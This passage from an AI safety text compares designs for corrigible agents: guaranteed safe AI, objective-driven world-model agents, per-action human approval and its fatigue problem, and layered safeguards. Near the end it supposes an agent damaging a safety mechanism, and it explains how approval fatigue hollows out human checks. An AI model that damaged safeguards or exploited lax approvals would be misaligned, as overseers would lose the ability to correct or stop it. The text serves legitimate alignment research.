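Guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues described in 2024, is a family of approaches with three components: a world model, a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will satisfy that statement or proves an upper bound on the chance that it won't. This would reverse the first loss, because the proof would apply to the system engineers actually run. But the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Engineers can model a chip or a simple controller precisely enough for this to work, but they would find it much harder to model how two administrators will react when a meeting disappears from their calendar.

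Yann LeCun's 2022 objective-driven design comes closest to an agent with an explicit objective and world model. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores the predictions, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Designers would make part of the cost module unchangeable. If such an agent worked well, an engineer could in principle apply all four techniques to it by changing the costs, altering the world model or sampling from the better plans.

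Parts of this design exist. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained mainly on video, and used it to control robot arms. The robot received a picture of the goal, predicted the effects of many possible movements and chose the one whose predicted result was closest to the picture. It picked up and moved unfamiliar objects successfully in about 65% to 80% of attempts, which shows that planning with a learned model can work outside games. But moving a cup is much simpler than office work, the robot judged movements only by how close they would bring it to the goal picture, and nobody tested whether it would accept shutdown.

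### Whether explicit parts are worth their cost

Soares and colleagues put corrigibility ahead of performance. They thought that failing to produce corrigible agents seemed reason enough to give up on a project, approach or method. Hudson wants goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and complains that earlier research didn't specify any. Google DeepMind's safety plan gives performance even more weight and rejects quantilization largely because it would perform worse.

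Nayebi's design requires the agent to wait for approval before every action. If a coding agent makes 200 tool calls and each approval takes 30 seconds, someone has to spend 100 minutes on approvals. Syed and colleagues define agentic AI partly as AI that people check much less often than it acts, so an agent that always waited would hardly count as agentic. They also list approval fatigue among the risks of keeping people involved. By the 150th request, the person may be approving everything without reading it, and the formal guarantee would then protect very little. Asking only before important actions would take less time, but the agent would have to judge which actions are important, and the theorem doesn't cover that judgment.

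Separate parts don't always reduce performance. MuZero has an explicit model and plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. But it could practise millions of games, each of which ended with a clear result. Its model learned only what helped it predict rewards, good moves and the likely winner, so its internal states needn't mean anything to a human. There seems to be no comparable result for work such as managing a calendar, where the agent would need a model of how people behave. We therefore don't know how much separate parts would reduce performance in the jobs that language-model agents now do.

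The disagreement over how much performance to give up for a proof is partly about whether people will be able to recover from mistakes. Developers can test and retrain a calendar agent, and an office that lost one review could hold another, so giving up much performance for a proof would make little sense. Harms expects that a serious mistake with a superintelligent system could leave nobody able to try again. If that is right, a guarantee that holds the first time might justify a large loss of performance. Holtman, who also favours explicit parts, doesn't think they can provide quite that guarantee. The world model may be wrong in a way that matters, or the agent may damage a safety mechanism for a reason nobody considered. Holtman therefore recommends several independent safeguards, and considers how much remaining risk to accept for the benefits of a particular system a question for public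 policy.
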